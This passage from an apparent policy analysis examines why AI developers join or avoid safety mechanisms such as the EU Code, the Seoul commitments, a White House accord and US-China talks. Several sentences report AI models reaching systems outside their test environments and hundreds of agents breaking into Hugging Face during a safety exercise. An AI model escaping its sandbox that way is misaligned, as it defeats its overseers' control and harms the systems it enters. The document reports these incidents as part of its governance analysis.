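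The first deal benefits both parties and immediately pays for some safety research, even if no other laboratory ever takes part, so the broker does not need a critical mass. Kapelko builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which competition can push laboratories to deploy AI even when the expected result, counting the risk of catastrophe, is a loss. Tan calls this the "Suicide Region". Kapelko proves that enough fee-funded research eventually closes this region, given several assumptions about the fee, the research and the race.

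The fee is the weakest point. Sharing resources makes both laboratories faster, which leaves less time for safety research, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra damage that a deal is expected to cause. But the laboratories will pay that fee only if it is less than what they gain from the deal. Combining Kapelko's formulas for the fee and the gain, and ignoring the broker's running costs, gives this condition:

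D < μ(Vᵢ + Vⱼ) / (2λe^(−λτ))

D is the damage from a catastrophe, Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the values of the two laboratories, and μ is the rate at which those values grow. τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, and λ is how quickly that research succeeds. The size of the deal no longer appears, because a more valuable deal also speeds up the race more.

If the laboratories' values grow by 50% a year and two years of research have a 63% chance of making deployment safe (λ = 0.5), the right fee is affordable only if a catastrophe would do less damage than 1.4 times the two companies' combined value. If the chance of safe deployment were 98% (λ = 2), the limit would rise only to 6.8 times. A catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would exceed both limits. The broker would have to charge so much that no deals took place, or charge too little and, in Kapelko's words, subsidise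 "the very damage it works against".

The research also has to improve safety without making AI more capable, but some of it will do both. Kapelko calculates a limit on this leakage, above which the fund cannot win its race against the leading developer however many deals the broker arranges. In a more exact version of the model, if there is any leakage at all, enough deals will make the fund fall behind. The proposal would measure leakage project by project and finance only research below a cut-off, but Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell which research on the inner workings of models is safe to fund.

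Laboratories that have met through the broker might make their next deal without it. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to prevent this. That is plausible in a small industry where everyone deals repeatedly, as long as future deals are worth more than the fees saved. The proposal also assumes that direct deals are too expensive to be common. But its formal condition requires only that arranging one costs more than some fraction of the gain, so a direct deal could meet the condition and still be profitable.

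Felstead expects antitrust scrutiny to deter competitors from pooling computing power and research, so a broker would face that barrier too. The broker could also do little between the American and Chinese governments. Kapelko concedes that export controls and investment rules make a deal between their national programmes very unlikely, and sees the broker as serving participants that can cooperate across blocs without breaking those controls. Within a single bloc, government pressure or funding might lead laboratories to ignore the broker.

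Even a successful broker would add nothing to effective coverage, because a laboratory that pays the fee can still train whatever it likes. Brokering is more promising as a way to attract founding members to a mechanism that has rules. Such a mechanism would speed up the race less if it brokered only joint safety work, such as shared testing or defences against theft. In the five-developer example, a service worth just over 0.048 to A would be enough to make A join first.

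## Finding out why developers stay outside mechanisms that exist

When a developer stays outside a working mechanism, the reason is usually some term of its joining margin. The exceptions are cases where the law is an obstacle or a government makes the decision. The next table gives an observable sign and a remedy for each case.

| Cause | Observable sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low membership value | Developers ignore the mechanism instead of arguing about its terms, and members rarely use its services | Reserve useful benefits for members |
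| High compliance cost | The developer objects to particular duties or accepts only some of them | Drop, delay or subsidise the costliest duties |
| Strong outside payoff | The developer stays out even after the duties become lighter | Restrict outsiders' access to chips and markets, or let the leader keep part of its lead |
| Low or doubted coverage | The developer asks who else has joined and how anyone would check them | Add a minimum participation clause and publish evidence of verification |
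| Fear of false sanctions | The developer asks for clearer definitions, a right of appeal or limits on inspectors' discretion | Make tests more accurate and rules more precise |
| Legal barriers | The developer adopts the practice alone but will not sign with competitors | Obtain guidance from regulators or put the duty into law |
| A government that decides for the developer | All the developers in one country join or stay out together | Negotiate with the government |

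A developer's stated reason for staying out is a poor guide to which row the developer belongs in. A company that stays out because it expects to win the race may complain about paperwork instead. The same complaint can also fit two rows. A company might say "the rules are too vague" because it fears an unfair fine or because it fears the legal bills.

A more reliable method is to watch what happens when a single term changes. In the numerical example, with coverage at 0.60 and an outside payoff of zero, the developer has a margin of 0.192 and joins. Each row of the next table changes one input so that the developer refuses by nearly the same amount, then shows the developer's margin after three possible reforms.

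| Why it refuses | Margin | Compliance costs halved | False sanctions halved | Coverage raised to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compliance cost (C = 0.50) | −0.108 | 0.142 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Fear of false sanctions (pₕ = 0.265) | −0.107 | −0.007 | 0.087 | 0.133 |
| Strong outside payoff (O₀ = 0.30) | −0.108 | −0.008 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Low membership value (ΔV = 0.30) | −0.108 | −0.008 | −0.064 | −0.018 |

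Halving compliance costs brings in only a developer that stayed out because of them, and the same is true of halving false sanctions. A developer that stays out after both reforms but joins when coverage rises probably either has a good outside option or doubted the earlier coverage figures. If it doubted the figures, better evidence about the existing members would bring it in even if no other developer joined first. If none of these reforms brings a developer in, membership is probably worth too little to it.

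Real mechanisms rarely change one term at a time. The nearest substitute is to compare how the same companies responded to different mechanisms.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Union published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they obey the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Companies outside the Code can expect more inspections, according to Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

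Because the Act binds everyone, a company that refuses to sign the Code is still regulated. Suppose that complying with the Act costs a company 0.20 whether or not it signs, and that proving compliance costs 0.06 outside the Code and 0.02 inside. The company then gains by signing if the Code's additional duties cost less than 0.04. The number of other signatories hardly matters, since the Act restrains rivals either way. The Code therefore had little or no coverage threshold, which probably helped it attract signatories without a minimum participation clause.

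By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Their signatures show that they expected to gain from an easier way to obey a law they already faced, but not whether they would accept a mechanism worth joining only if their rivals joined too.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. In 2025 the company said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. Its partial signature fits that explanation, since a company with a general objection to European oversight would have had no reason to sign the safety chapter. It is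 also a good argument for dividing a mechanism into parts, because xAI might have refused the whole Code if the EU had offered it as a single package, and nobody could have told which part it objected to.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also shared other companies' fear that European over-reach would hold back the development and use of frontier models. The complaint about scope concerns the burden of compliance, while the one about uncertainty fits a fear of false sanctions, because a company that can't tell what a rule requires may break it while trying to obey.

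Meta gave these reasons, but other causes could have led to the same refusal. At the time, Meta was publishing the weights of its main models, which makes their risks harder to manage. Meta may also have hoped that the EU would soften its rules. Kroet reported that the heads of some European companies were asking for more time to comply, and a company that expected looser rules would have had little reason to accept extra duties early.

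Later events are a weak test of the complaint about uncertainty. The Commission published further guidance on the Act's rules for general-purpose models on the day Meta announced its refusal. Fourteen months later, Meta was still not on the list of signatories. Either the guidance left too much unclear or uncertainty was not the main obstacle. A better test would be to offer Meta a version of the Code without the duties it thinks go beyond the Act.

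No Chinese developer is on the list either, and the reasons have to be inferred. Some may sell too little in Europe to benefit much from an easier route to compliance. Others might have to change their practices more than American companies would. Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of 10 leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. The Chinese government may also prefer its companies to stay out of a European scheme.

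General hostility to safety rules seems a less likely explanation. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the report, though it does not commit their employers to anything.

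### The Seoul commitments

Some Chinese developers had already signed an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies accepted the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The 20 included Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI from China and all the leading American laboratories.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. The company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The pledge did not provide for inspectors or penalties.

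METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. All 12 had signed the pledge, but none of the three Chinese signatories was among them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework before the summit, so at most nine of the 20 signatories published their first framework because of the pledge.

The eight companies that failed to deliver had signed as readily as the others. A designer who counted signatures in May 2024 would have overestimated how many companies were willing to do even the paperwork. This is the main danger of using an easy promise to recruit members for a mechanism with real duties.

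### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is American, so it is useful here only as a comparison. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight. The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems without permission. A company team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common auditor or testing method.

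The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke its promises would risk damaging its reputation and displeasing the government, but a company that intended to do very little could still sign it without giving up much.

Signing a pledge can be much stronger evidence that a developer would join a costly mechanism if the pledge itself is expensive. Suppose half of all developers would join. If 95% of those developers and 90% of the rest would sign a free pledge, a signature raises the chance that the signer would join from 50% to only 51%. If the pledge is expensive, so that 60% of the willing developers sign but only 10% of the others do, a signature raises the chance to 86%.

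Refusing to sign the free pledge would be more informative than signing it. A refusal would lower the chance from 50% to 33% that the developer is willing to join a costly mechanism. But this holds only if the developer had the opportunity to sign.

That caveat applies to the companies that came to the White House and did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, those present included chief executives Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign. AMD makes chips and Palantir is mainly a software company, so the Accord's duties may not have seemed to apply to them. Microsoft and Amazon do train general-purpose models, so it is harder to explain why they didn't sign. Both had signed the EU's stricter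 Code, so it would be rash to conclude that they object to oversight.

The six signatories may have accepted the Accord because it called for measures they already wanted to take. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, so they needed better controls whether or not they signed. The companies also depend on the administration's goodwill, since the government had shown in June that it could force a developer to withdraw its models.

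On 3 December, the companies and the administration set some dates for the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House announcement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
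| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to judge how good the auditor is, particularly when companies set their own standards. The Accord covers all five American laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity, while the safety chapter of the EU's Code covers about 84% of those laboratories' combined capacity, because Meta has not signed it. But in early December an analyst should estimate effective coverage under the Accord at close to zero, since the signatories have until the end of the month to hire auditors.

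The main argument for company accords over waiting for a treaty is speed. The Accord's first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, whereas the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has still not taken effect. An accord can also lead to law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this one a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become regulations.

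Early audits could also give treaty designers the real figures they lack on the cost of compliance and how often auditors make mistakes. But without a common method, companies' results may not be comparable. The signatories could fix this at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold to develop standards. Competitors might avoid such meetings for fear of antitrust law, but an invitation from the White House may have reassured them.

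The objection is that an accord may replace law instead of preparing for it. A president who thinks companies should police themselves can point to the Accord as proof that they do. The Accord also cannot restrain a Chinese developer or an American one that declines to sign. Starting with an accord makes sense for light duties that would benefit companies even if they acted alone, but much less sense for a pause, which is worth accepting only if rivals pause too.

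### The same companies under different rules

Comparing the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code and the Accord gives a better idea of why companies join than looking at each by itself.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
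| Nvidia | Signed | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | Signed | Not on the list | Did not sign |

Meta, the most revealing case, accepted two sets of promises that no court can enforce and refused the one set linked to binding law. This fits Kaplan's complaints about legal uncertainty and excessive duties, and it counts against the idea that Meta rejects every outside check on its models.

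But the Code and the Accord differ in more than their legal force. Only the Code covers copyright. The EU asked Meta to sign the Code, while the president of Meta's home country asked it to sign the Accord. In the fourteen months between Meta's refusal and its signature, its models became more capable and it had a testing incident of its own. Any of these differences could explain why Meta refused the Code and signed the Accord.

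Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three, but this is less informative than it looks, because the audits, reports and published frameworks they accepted did not require them to slow down or give up a commercial lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have come closest to discussing such concessions in their statements about pacing development, which are conditional on what their rivals do.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

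A mechanism covering both leading countries depends on their governments, because neither would let its companies accept limits it opposed. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. The dialogue began in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the leaders' summit later that month, the White House announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

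The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session.

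Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military operation. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, so it is poor evidence that either country would accept limits on development.

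The incident channel requires more of a government, which has to admit that something has gone wrong in order to use it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This has already happened in the United States, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

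Neither government can warn the other about an incident until it knows what happened. Triolo argues that both would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The two governments have also struggled to use older lines of communication. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* recalls that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the new channel, because it requires both sides only to recognise a shared vulnerability, not to trust each other. A government that joins gets a warning it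 could not otherwise have had, gives up a modest amount of secrecy, and does not have to slow its own developers.

### Why the two governments go no further

The American government says it is stopping there because of its lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" at a press conference on 20 November, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent gave a defensive reason, arguing that American laboratories must stay ahead to protect the country from dangerous Chinese models. Both reasons describe a high payoff from staying outside a mechanism.

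The Chinese government says it wants AI to remain under human control, and Xi repeated this in Shenzhen. It seems to object more to measures that might stop China from catching up than to safety rules themselves. In July, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", and a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

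Recent events have given each government more reason to doubt the other. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. China denied the accusation. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the new rules. Such restrictions lower China's chance of winning outside an agreement, but they also support the suspicion that American safety policy is meant to hold China back.

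These statements are public positions in a negotiation, so a government that privately doubted it could win might still sound confident to get better terms. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

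An agreement that would benefit both governments can still fail if both are optimistic about winning a race. In Aarne and Petrie's example, an agreement is worth 2 in total, and racing is worth 1.35 times a side's chance of winning. If Washington puts its chance at 90% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, they expect racing to be worth 1.215 and 0.81, or 2.025 together. No division of 2 can then give both sides as much as they expect from racing. Exchanging information about models and computing power might help by making these estimates more realistic, though it could also persuade the stronger side that it is right to race.

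In a Korea Times column, Thorbecke recommends modest aims for the talks. Each government should learn enough about the other's fears and safety work that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness, and neither should trade access to chips for safety promises. This advice suits an incident hotline better than a treaty limiting frontier development. Keeping chips and safety separate would protect the hotline from trade disputes, but it would also rule out one of the few concessions that might persuade China to join an agreement that required large sacrifices.

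### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, and Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) both list Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members.

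The agreement commits the organisation to promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said "every nation needs a seat at the table". A country with no frontier developer gives up little by joining such a body, and gains a say in it and perhaps some help with its own AI industry.

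The number of founding members, twenty-nine, is therefore a poor guide to coverage. Of the countries that Xinhua names, only China has frontier developers, and its companies own a small share of the world's AI computing power. The aims reported by Xinhua do not include inspecting data centres or limiting training, so even that share is not yet effectively covered.

The United States is not among the founders that Xinhua names, and American companies cannot join an organisation of states on their own. The government may have stayed out because of Trump's stated opposition to rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, or because China leads the organisation and hosts its headquarters. A mechanism with similar duties and a neutral host would help distinguish between these explanations. If the United States joined it, China's leadership was probably the obstacle, and a designer should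 change the host before weakening the rules.
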